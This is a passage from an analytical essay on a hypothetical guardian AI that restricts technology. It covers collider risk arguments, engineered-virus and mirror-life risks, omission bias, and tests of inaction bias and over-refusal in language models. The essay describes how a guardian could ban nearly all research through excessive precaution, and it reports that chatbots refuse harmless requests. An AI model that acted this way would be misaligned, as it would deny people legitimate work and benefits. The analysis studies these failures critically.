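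Humans took roughly 250,000 years to reach a technological society. Rodriguez expects survivors to rebuild one much faster, because they would have books, seeds, scrap metal and old engines to learn from, even though fuels would be harder to reach. Her best guess is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000. If only natural extinction could stop them, she puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent.

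She later warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong and that she was now somewhat more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for a very long time. Surviving machines may also help less than hoped. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that without industry, people might not be able to keep even standby generators running for long.

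The main problem for a guardian's civilization is that a fast recovery depends on what the survivors know. Rodriguez thinks recovery becomes much harder once everyone who ran the old systems has died. If a guardian had run the power stations and drug factories for centuries, nobody alive when it failed would ever have run them. But if people had run them under the guardian's supervision, its failure might not cause a collapse at all. The guardian's makers could therefore reduce *u* considerably by giving it fewer jobs.

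A more centralized world might also collapse more often. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. It assumed that a society under one ruler keeps 50 to 70 percent of its technology in a collapse and recovers in 40 to 60 years, but may collapse repeatedly when resources are scarce or dangers are frequent. Across the scenarios, the results depended most on how fast people used up resources and how much of those resources they regained after a collapse. The simulation helps show which quantities matter, but Blanco and colleagues chose the figures for each kind of government by reasoning, not from historical data.

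### How the four designs compare

| Design | Chance that the guardian goes wrong | What people have left if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | Lower, because it meets few new situations | Old skills, if people still do the work themselves |
| Guardian-only research | Higher, because it keeps learning | Defences that nobody else understands |
| Selective permission | Higher, because it must judge new technologies | Working laboratories, except in the banned fields |
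| Temporary freeze | Depends on the guardian's duties, but for a limited time | Most of their skills after a short freeze, far fewer after a long one |

Letting only the guardian do research works best against asteroids and evolving diseases, but it leaves people badly prepared if the guardian fails. After a few centuries, the guardian's medicine could be so far ahead of human knowledge that nobody else could make it. Under a full freeze, people would at least understand the technology they had.

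Whether the research is still worthwhile depends on how large the outside dangers are. Suppose it cuts natural risk from 1 in 100,000 per year to 1 in a million, and the guardian goes wrong once in 10,000 years. The gain disappears if relying on the guardian's inventions raises *u* by more than 9 percentage points.

Selective permission leaves people in the strongest position, because they still have scientists who can investigate something unexpected. But they would be least prepared in the banned fields, which an attacker might exploit first if the guardian broke down. After a temporary freeze of 30 years, many people trained before it would still be working. The 200 years Goertzel proposes would span about eight generations, so people's expertise would depend on what each generation had taught the next.

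### Keeping people able to manage alone

The simplest remedy is to store knowledge. A guardian's makers could print manuals on durable material, keep seeds and tools in many places, and include simple machines that survivors could take apart and copy. This would save people from rediscovering a great deal. Stored knowledge would not replace practice, as the engineers who tried to remake Fogbank found, and a manual from the start of the freeze would not cover anything the guardian had invented since.

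The guardian could keep adding its discoveries to the archive, but many of them would be the dangerous knowledge it was hiding. Its makers could seal the dangerous part and have it open only if the guardian stopped working. This might help after a breakdown, though a false alarm would release the dangerous knowledge. It would be useless if the guardian's goals drifted, because the guardian could keep that part shut.

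People could also practise working without the guardian. Hospitals could treat some patients without its help, and towns could run their own water and power for a month each year. The Polish study is a little discouraging, since its doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations and still seemed to get worse. Longer periods without AI might work better, if Pedersen and colleagues are right that the effect fades.

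Skills can last for centuries when each generation has to use them. Carpenters in Japan have rebuilt the wooden shrine at Ise about every 20 years since the late seventh century, apart from a gap of more than a century during civil wars. But they know what they will have to build. Doctors facing a new virus would have to solve a problem that nobody had solved, and people learn to do that mainly by doing research. A guardian could let a few universities study harmless viruses for practice.

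## Banning basic science because of speculative catastrophes

A guardian AI that let universities continue their research would have to decide which experiments were safe enough. Research on dangerous viruses is a fairly clear case, because people already know what a virus can do. Particle colliders are harder to judge, because the disasters that critics feared would destroy the planet but almost certainly cannot happen.

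Two colliders attracted most of this fear. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up in New York State in 2000, and the European laboratory CERN started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008. Both ran for years without causing a catastrophe, but the people who approved them had to decide before they had that evidence.

### What people feared from colliders

The critics worried about three mechanisms:

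- Vacuum decay: empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a collision pushed one point into a lower state, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- Strangelets: these are hypothetical clumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei and convert them, until it had consumed the Earth.
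- Black holes: if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. One that did not evaporate might slowly swallow the planet.

Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to reject all three disaster scenarios. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by four physicists, called the mechanisms "firmly excluded". But new colliders are built partly to test theories, so physicists also wanted evidence that depended on theory as little as possible.

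*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), CERN's own assessment, notes that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have struck the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, some with more energy than the LHC's collisions. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so already.

The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions does not by itself show that colliders are safe. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything dangerous it creates keeps moving fast and may pass straight through the Earth, whereas two collider beams meet head-on and may create something slow enough to stay.

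Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, close the gap for black holes in stages:

1. Quantum theory predicts that such a black hole would evaporate almost instantly.
2. If it did not, it would often start with an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both are still here.
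3. A stable black hole might somehow lose its charge. If the extra dimensions change gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, it would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to grow dangerous inside the Earth.
4. If they change gravity at distances above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers see such stars that are over a billion years old.

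The ranges in the last two steps overlap, so together they cover every case. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal critique, objects that the argument ultimately depends on eight white dwarfs, and that a CERN committee nevertheless called the safety case "proof". Eight stars are not many, but they matter only if the earlier steps have failed. Each larger collider also raises the question again. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

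### Why the Earth's survival is weak evidence

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a different flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. It is subject to survivorship bias, which can also distort humanity's own record, because people would find their planet intact even if collisions often destroyed planets. To avoid this bias, Tegmark and Bostrom looked at the other planets in the solar system. None has collapsed into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and people would probably still be here to notice if one had.

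Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way, because it would arrive at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet first. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay often wiped out regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached their region. But the Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. Assuming that the dangerous collisions occur in nature at least 1,000 times as often as in colliders, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

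In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply to an earlier version, the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that a strangelet cannot destroy a planet before the planet forms, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about strangelets. He was right, and the revised paper relies on the date mainly for vacuum decay. Kent also noted that, on the most cautious assumptions, the relevant collisions happen only 10 times as often in nature as in colliders, which would weaken the limit to 10^-10. He denied that even a one-in-a-trillion risk was obviously small enough.

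### How small a risk is small enough?

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complained that physicists had called their upper limits on the risk reassuring without asking what risk people should accept. One group had calculated that RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth with a strangelet was below 1 in 50 million over ten years. With six billion people then alive, a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths. Kent thought that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

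The RHIC safety review was worse at first. An early draft described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and a later version omitted the phrase after Kent objected. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. But if a limit is the only reassurance offered, it is reasonable to ask whether people would accept a risk that large.

Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the chance of an accident that kills a handful of people below one in a million per year. To be consistent with those rules, the chance of an accident that kills everyone would have to be below about 10^-15 per year. If future generations over the next billion years count too, the limit falls to about 10^-22.

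Some people at the laboratories preferred to compare the risk from a collider with the risk from a giant asteroid, which Kent put at around 10^-9 per year. On this view, a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. Kent was unconvinced, because the owners of a factory that kills people cannot excuse the deaths by saying the victims would have died eventually anyway. He accepted that the benefits of research could justify some risk, as long as its supporters made that case openly.

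### When the safety argument might be wrong

Standards like Kent's also raise the problem of how anyone could know that a risk is so small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only if its own argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | unsound) × P(unsound)

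Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possible error alone then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million (1/1,000 × 1/10,000), which makes the overall risk about a hundred times the report's figure.

| Risk according to the report | Overall risk, with the same chance of error |
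|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10 million |
| 10^-40 | About 1 in 10 million |

The last row is a real example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10^-40. Once the calculated risk is much smaller than the risk from possible errors, lowering it further adds hardly any safety.

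An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they scrutinized them all closely. The argument in one strangelet paper took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in the argument. RHIC had already been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw in treating our survival as evidence of safety.

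The chance of disaster if the argument is wrong is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their example, which raises the overall risk to one in a million. A physicist could fairly reply that most flawed arguments for safety still reach the right conclusion, because most experiments are harmless. Ord and colleagues would want a separate argument to support whatever low figure the physicist chose.

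If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the chance that both fail is one in a million. This is the strength of Giddings and Mangano's successive stages. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* also suggests assigning one team to make the case for safety and another to attack it.

### How a strict guardian could ban almost anything

A guardian AI could turn this sensible advice into a nearly universal ban. Suppose it adopts Kent's limit of 10^-15 for each experiment and the error rates in the example above. Physicists would need four fully independent safety arguments to meet that limit, and six to meet the limit of 10^-22. They could hardly ever show this independence, since most arguments would rely on some of the same physics. The guardian could therefore refuse an experiment without finding a mistake in the safety case.

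*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses "Pascal's mugging", the worry that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answer this worry with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it will not destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the risks cancel.

The reply works for pencils, but it is weaker for a new kind of experiment. Somebody can usually describe how the experiment might cause a catastrophe, but nobody can describe the one its results might prevent. A guardian that counts only dangers with a known mechanism will therefore count the risk of running the experiment but not the risk of banning it.

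Under Steel's consistency test, the guardian would also have to apply the formula to its own ban. The ban rests on the argument that nobody will ever need the cancelled research, and that argument may be wrong. If it has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of error, and the same 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is wrong, the ban is as dangerous as the experiment. The guardian itself would fail Kent's test by a wide margin, since nobody could show that a machine with power over the whole world had less than a 10^-15 chance per year of killing everyone.

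This problem mostly affects selective permission, because a full freeze stops new colliders without any calculation. Guardian-only research would not make colliders safer, since a strangelet would be just as deadly if the guardian made it. A temporary freeze could help if physicists used the time to check one another's arguments before anyone switched on a new collider.

### Clancy's estimate for biology

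In biology, forecasters have at least tried to estimate the danger. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares a world that does science as usual with one that pauses it for a year. A year of science eventually makes people richer and healthier, but it also means small groups can engineer deadly viruses a year sooner.

He introduces the model with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The year of science gives the child one more year of exposure to engineered viruses, with an extra chance *d* of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The benefits arrive slowly, so only the grandchild receives them. Clancy estimates that higher income adds 0.125 percent to the value of the grandchild's life and better health adds 0.261 percent. The parent should therefore want the science if

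2*d* < 0.125% + 0.261%

which means a *d* below about 0.2 percent per year. His full model assumes that discoveries take 74 years on average to reach people around the world, and it discounts the future by 2 percent a year because the world may change beyond prediction. The more realistic version of the full model breaks even at about 0.13 percent. That is roughly the death rate from covid-19 in 2021, repeated every year.

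To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a good record of prediction, debated long-run risks with specialists. Up to 89 superforecasters and only 14 biosecurity experts answered the relevant questions.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of dying from an engineered virus, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
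| Chance of human extinction from one, per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the long-run future at which a pause becomes better | 19,000 to 91,000 years of today's world | 95 to 470 years |

Both groups' estimates of ordinary deaths are far below the break-even rate, so science is clearly worthwhile if extinction is impossible. In that case, its return in the realistic version is 48 to 69 times the benefit of giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

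The possibility of extinction can reverse this result. On the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 11 extra days of life for everyone now alive. A 1 in 625,000 chance of losing a future worth 19,000 years is also an expected loss of about 11 days. Someone who expects humanity to last a million years would therefore prefer the pause on either group's forecast, while someone who cares mainly about the next few generations would prefer the science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' view.

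Other assumptions matter less. If the danger began next year instead of in 15 years, the return would fall by only about 5 percent using the experts' figures. If the dangerous knowledge is already public, a pause would lose the benefits of science without reducing the danger. Clancy also considers whether science might end the danger, since research agencies have often responded quickly to new diseases. Both groups expect the risk of engineered pandemics to decline after 2050, in which case faster science might shorten the dangerous period.

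A guardian would need more than this model to set its policy, because a one-year pause delays the danger, while a permanent ban might prevent it but would also give up far more than one year of benefits. The same tournament also gives a reason to hesitate about banning virology. The superforecasters saw a 4 percent chance that an engineered disease would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3.6 percent chance that a non-engineered disease would. Most of those outbreaks would fall far short of extinction, but people would want vaccines against both kinds of disease.

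### Mirror life

Some of the scientists closest to the work on mirror life asked for restraint themselves. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it.

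In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says several of them had once considered mirror organisms a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. According to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, they opposed creating mirror organisms without compelling evidence of safety and asked funders to refuse such projects. They would still allow research on single mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

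The campaign has since grown. In July 2026, the American research institute RAND published *Mirror Life*, which proposes a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating a mirror organism. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND wants to act this early because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND also wants the United States to work openly with China, because secrecy would encourage a race. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General also issued a warning in 2026, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem.

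Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the danger is still a prediction. KZ24 adds that British scientific advisers are uncertain, because reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. A mirror bacterium would also find fewer nutrients it could use.

Even so, mirror life is a much better candidate for a ban than colliders. A collider disaster would require several things that are very unlikely under established physics, while the case against mirror bacteria mostly extends what biologists already know about infection. Cosmic rays have also caused countless high-energy collisions without disaster, but there is no comparable natural evidence that mirror bacteria are safe.

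Possible errors in the arguments also affect the two cases differently. Suppose the biologists' argument implies a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if a mirror bacterium escapes, and there is an even chance that the argument is completely wrong and the bacterium is harmless. The overall risk is then 5 percent, so the doubt only halves it. Doubt makes a huge difference when an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, because the risk could be far higher if the argument is wrong.

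A ban on making mirror cells would also sacrifice less research than a ban on collider experiments. Scientists can develop most of the promising drugs from mirror molecules without making a living cell, but physicists have to collide particles to learn what happens in a collision.

A guardian would still have to decide where to stop the research. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which work to restrict and which to just watch. The mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell's machinery for making proteins, is a difficult case. It could produce useful drugs, but RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* describes it as a direct step towards a mirror organism.

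Selective permission suits this problem well, because the guardian could forbid the organism and license the molecules. A full freeze would prevent the organism but also stop the drugs. Under guardian-only research, the guardian might make a mirror bacterium to develop a defence, and an escape from its laboratory would be as bad as an escape from any other. A temporary ban could last until there was good evidence of safety, as the 38 scientists proposed, provided that people could still gather that evidence without building the organism.

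### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Mirror life is unusual because scientists can name both the dangerous product and the benefits they want to keep. With most basic research, they can name neither. In the 1960s, biologists found a bacterium in Yellowstone's hot springs. A heat-resistant enzyme from it later made it practical to copy DNA in a test tube, a method laboratories use to detect viruses. If a guardian AI had asked those biologists how their work would protect people, they would have had no good answer.

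Particle physics has had similar effects. Physicists first saw the light that electrons give off in some accelerators as wasted energy. Researchers now build machines to produce this light. In early 2020 they used its X-rays to map an enzyme that the covid-19 virus needs to multiply, which helped them look for drugs.

Clancy reports that 61 percent of American patents from 1975 to 2015 can be traced to a scientific article, often through other patents, and that a discovery typically takes about 20 years to affect technology. A guardian that judged a field by its uses after ten years would therefore often close it too soon. A policy of developing protective technologies first offers little guidance on basic science, because nobody knows yet which technology a discovery will lead to.

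Suppose a guardian considers 1,000 obscure lines of research, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to an important defence. If it bans them one at a time because they have no protective use, it will be right about nearly all of them. But the chance that at least one would have produced a defence is about 86 percent, and a guardian that reviews each project separately will overlook most of that loss.

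The same arithmetic applies to danger. If each line of research also had a 1 in 500 chance of leading to one of the black balls in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the chance of finding at least one would also be 86 percent. The case for allowing basic research therefore depends on useful surprises being more common than fatal ones, or on somebody noticing the fatal ones in time. The scientists who warned about mirror life noticed the danger at least ten years ahead, by their own estimate, because they understood the biology.

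A guardian practising selective permission could allow basic research by default and step in when scientists describe a plausible route to disaster, but it would have to give up strong precaution. Guardian-only research could also produce useful surprises, and the guardian could keep the dangerous ones to itself, but only if it studied questions with no obvious bearing on safety. If the guardian temporarily froze only basic research, the harm would come late. At Clancy's typical delay, defences based on earlier discoveries would keep arriving for about 20 years, followed by a gap about as long as the freeze.

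## Harm done and harm allowed in a protective AI's objective

The makers of a guardian AI could choose selective permission and still end up with a full freeze. If the guardian gives much less weight to deaths from banning a medicine than to deaths from the medicine, it will reject one useful technology after another, each time for what looks like a good reason.

### How a weighting becomes a freeze

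Suppose that a technology would cause 100 deaths and prevent 10,000. Each death it causes counts as 1, and each death the guardian allows by banning it counts as *w*. Permitting the technology then costs 100 and banning it costs 10,000 × *w*, so the guardian permits it only if

10,000 × *w* > 100

which means a *w* above 0.01. At 0.005, the guardian would let 10,000 people die to avoid 100 deaths. In general, a technology must prevent more than 1/*w* deaths for every death it causes.

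The next table assumes that useful technologies prevent between 1 and 10,000 deaths for each death they cause, with equal numbers of technologies in each tenfold range.

| Weight *w* on allowed deaths | Deaths a technology must prevent for each one it causes | Share of useful technologies permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | More than 10 | 75% |
| 0.01 | More than 100 | 50% |
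| 0.001 | More than 1,000 | 25% |
| 0.0001 | More than 10,000 | 0% |

The makers might give the guardian a tiny *w* by accident. They might tell it to minimize deaths from new technology and forget to mention any others, which sets *w* to zero. Or they might train it by penalizing it for every death they could trace to its approvals. People can rarely trace a death to the lack of an invention, so the guardian would learn to ignore such deaths.

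Taking the present as a baseline can have the same effect. If a disease already kills 10,000 people a year and the guardian's objective penalizes only harm beyond today's level, the objective gives a cure no credit for saving them but counts in full the 100 people it kills. A moving baseline is even worse. If deaths from resistant infections rise by 1 percent a year and the guardian compares each year with the last, it never finds more than a 1 percent rise, although the yearly toll grows sevenfold over 200 years.

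A low *w* is a form of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. Its effect depends on what happens when the guardian does nothing. Under strong precaution, people may not use a technology until the guardian approves it, so the bias makes the guardian reluctant to approve anything, and its inaction keeps a vaccine off the market. Where people may use anything until the guardian steps in, the same bias makes the guardian too slow to stop a weapon.

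### How people weigh the two kinds of harm

A guardian could learn how much weight to give harm it does and harm it allows from people's instructions or their ratings of its decisions. The best-known evidence on how people weigh the two comes from *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), in which students made a series of imaginary choices.

Ritov and Baron asked 53 students to imagine a disease that killed 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that could prevent it completely but had fatal side effects. The students said how many deaths from side effects the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Someone who counted all deaths equally would accept up to 9. Only 9 percent of the students gave an answer that high, while 57 percent chose a number from 1 to 8, and 23 percent would tolerate no deaths.

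The answers changed when the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. In that version, 47 percent accepted 9 deaths. The students seem to have objected mainly to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, even if more children lived as a result.

In a second experiment, students accepted an average of about 5.5 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 flu deaths, a *w* of about 0.55. They accepted about 7.1 when the deaths occurred because the vaccine failed to stop the flu. A guardian with the same attitude would rather approve a weak vaccine than a stronger one with side effects, even if the stronger one saved more children.

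Forty other students answered a more open question about how many flu deaths there would have to be before they vaccinated their own child. The weights in the last column follow from their average answers.

| Vaccine deaths per 100,000 | Flu deaths per 100,000 needed before vaccinating | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,584 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 4,316 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 10,693 | 0.09 |

A guardian that used the first of these weights would ban the technology that causes 100 deaths and prevents 10,000. But a few very large answers could have raised the averages, and the implied weight varies so much that no single number describes what people care about.

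Missing information made the students more cautious, but only about the vaccine. Ritov and Baron told some of them that an unidentifiable group of children was especially vulnerable to the side effects, though the overall death rate stayed the same. The average number of vaccine deaths they would accept fell from about 5.5 to 4.35. Telling students that an unidentifiable group was vulnerable to the flu made no significant difference. A guardian AI with this bias would treat every gap in its knowledge of a technology as a reason against allowing it, but would overlook gaps in its knowledge of a ban's possible effects.

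Connolly and Reb dispute this interpretation of the vaccination studies in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*. One weakness of the first experiment is that the answer that minimizes deaths was almost at the top of the scale, so a confused or careless student would usually look biased against vaccination. Ritov and Baron also mention earlier work in which people in a position of responsibility showed the opposite bias. A guardian AI would be in such a position, so its makers could accidentally teach it either bias.

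### Why a ban can outlast its reasons

Once a ban is in force, people may want to keep it simply because it is there. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested this tendency by asking 486 students, mostly in business schools, questions about budgets, investments and similar matters. In the neutral version of one question, the student had inherited money and had to choose among four investments. In the other versions, the student had inherited a portfolio already mostly invested in one of the four and could switch at almost no cost.

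Most options were more popular when presented as the existing arrangement. From the pooled answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option that would get half the votes in a neutral choice between two would get about 59 percent if it were already in place. They offer elections only as a metaphor, but by their formula a freeze could win a renewal vote even if only two in five people would choose it were it not already in place. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with over 600 Americans, found strong support for the effect in three of the four questions it repeated.

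The students had no money at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also examined the real health insurance choices of Harvard University employees. Among employees aged 42 to 51, about 43 percent of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the older Blue Cross plan, compared with about 23 percent of new enrollees. Few people switched plans in most years, even though new ones had become available. Some may have had a good reason to stay, such as keeping their doctor.

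This comparison was possible because new employees did not already have a plan. If a worldwide freeze lasted a century, everyone would have grown up under it, so nobody could say how people would have voted without that experience.

Status quo bias, the preference for existing arrangements, may partly be omission bias, because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron separated the two with scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still preferred not to act, even though that meant accepting the change. This is encouraging for a temporary freeze that expires automatically, because reluctance to act would make people less likely to vote to renew it. If the freeze lasted until people voted to end it, the same reluctance would help to keep it going.

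### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to check for status quo bias. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If so, that person needs to explain why the present value is about the best. Only a few values can be better than all the values near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

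Suppose a guardian licenses 20 laboratories to study dangerous viruses and refuses to license another. To apply the test, we consider whether it should close one instead. If the guardian rejects both changes, it needs a reason why 20 is the right number. For example, its inspectors might be able to watch only 20 properly.

Applied to a full freeze, the test is whether people should give up some of the technology they already have. Most supporters of a freeze would say no, since going without insulin or sewage treatment would kill millions. They must then explain why technology should stop at the level it had reached when somebody switched on the guardian. If that had happened in 1920, the same preference for existing technology would have ruled out antibiotics.

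Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of answer. One is that the change itself would be too expensive, as switching to metric units might be for the United States. That is a good reason not to dismantle existing technology, but not much of a reason to forbid new inventions. Another is risk, which is a reason to keep things as they are only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains.

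A supporter of a freeze could give that second answer by appealing to Bostrom's urn. New inventions might include a black ball, while giving up old ones would not make people forget how to build weapons. This is a legitimate reason to treat the two directions differently, and the reversal test counts only against a freeze whose supporters have no such reason. Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs changes, that Bostrom and Ord miss one way to pass it, and that it is useful in fewer cases than they think.

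### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which helps when people defend the status quo by pointing to the disruption of changing it. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and that a safe gene therapy can raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. People should surely accept the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But if the higher intelligence is worth keeping, the therapy would have been worthwhile even without the poison.

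The same argument applies to antibiotics. Suppose bacteria become resistant to old drugs, and a guardian permits a new drug to bring deaths back to their previous level. Later the resistance fades, and with the new drug still available, deaths fall below that level. Nobody would want the guardian to ban the drug to restore the old death rate. The guardian should therefore have been willing to permit the drug before resistance became a problem.

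The argument is weaker for technology that can also do harm. If a guardian permitted the engineering of viruses to fight an epidemic, it might sensibly want to close the laboratories once the epidemic was over. Most countries similarly stopped routine smallpox vaccination when the disease was gone, because the protection was no longer worth the side effects. The double reversal test therefore supports selective permission for nearly harmless defences, but does not settle whether to permit defences that can also do harm.

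### Omission bias in language models

Nobody has built a guardian AI, but researchers have looked for omission bias in language models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that the models they tested preferred inaction more strongly than people did. They suspected that this bias came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

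Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) followed this up with a larger test in *OMIT the Action*, using 218 pairs of scenarios where Cheung and colleagues had used 13. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both to asking and to objecting leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so it is choosing inaction whatever happens to the deer.

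Eight models did this in 6 to 55 percent of cases, averaging 30 percent. Five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6 to 25 percent. Lee and colleagues had selected scenarios on which moral theories disagreed. The first eight models averaged only about 17 percent in a random sample from the wider set. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same family.

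The researchers then tried four ways of making the eight models think before answering.

| Instruction | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Argue against the first answer | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Imagine the default reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |

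The last instruction is a little like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, and it nearly doubled the bias it should have reduced. Telling a guardian to imagine the opposite default might therefore do more harm than good. Its makers could instead ask it, in separate trials, whether it would let a closed vaccine laboratory open and whether it would stop one that was about to open. If it answered "no" to both, they would know that its answers depended on the default.

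A model with less bias towards inaction isn't always better. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias among the eight models, but it chose to act in both versions 23 percent of the time. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) makes the general point in its title. A guardian biased towards action could be worse than one biased towards inaction, because it might close some laboratories and open others for no consistent reason.

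Another flaw in the test by Lee and colleagues is that inaction always meant answering "no", so a model that preferred that word would appear to prefer inaction. Cheung and colleagues had found such a preference in most of their models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed models' answers just by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". These results are a reason to test any future guardian for omission bias, but they are poor evidence of how strong the bias would be.

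### How developers treat excessive caution

Chatbots can also be too cautious and refuse harmless requests. In *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues asked several models 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused 38 percent of them outright. That model is now very old, but it shows how training against harmful answers can produce behavior its developers did not want.

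In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic treats excessive caution as a real risk. It accepts that refusing to help is sometimes right but doesn't regard a refusal as automatically safe. In the weighting example, this corresponds to a *w* well above zero.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes more sharply between doing harm and allowing it in a few extreme cases. It absolutely forbids Claude to help make weapons capable of mass casualties, but does not order Claude to use any available means to stop other people from making them. Claude can therefore obey all its absolute prohibitions at once by declining to act. A guardian AI could not do its job this way, because its job is to prevent disasters caused by other people, and an order to prevent them whatever the consequences could justify almost any action.

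### When the difference between doing and allowing matters

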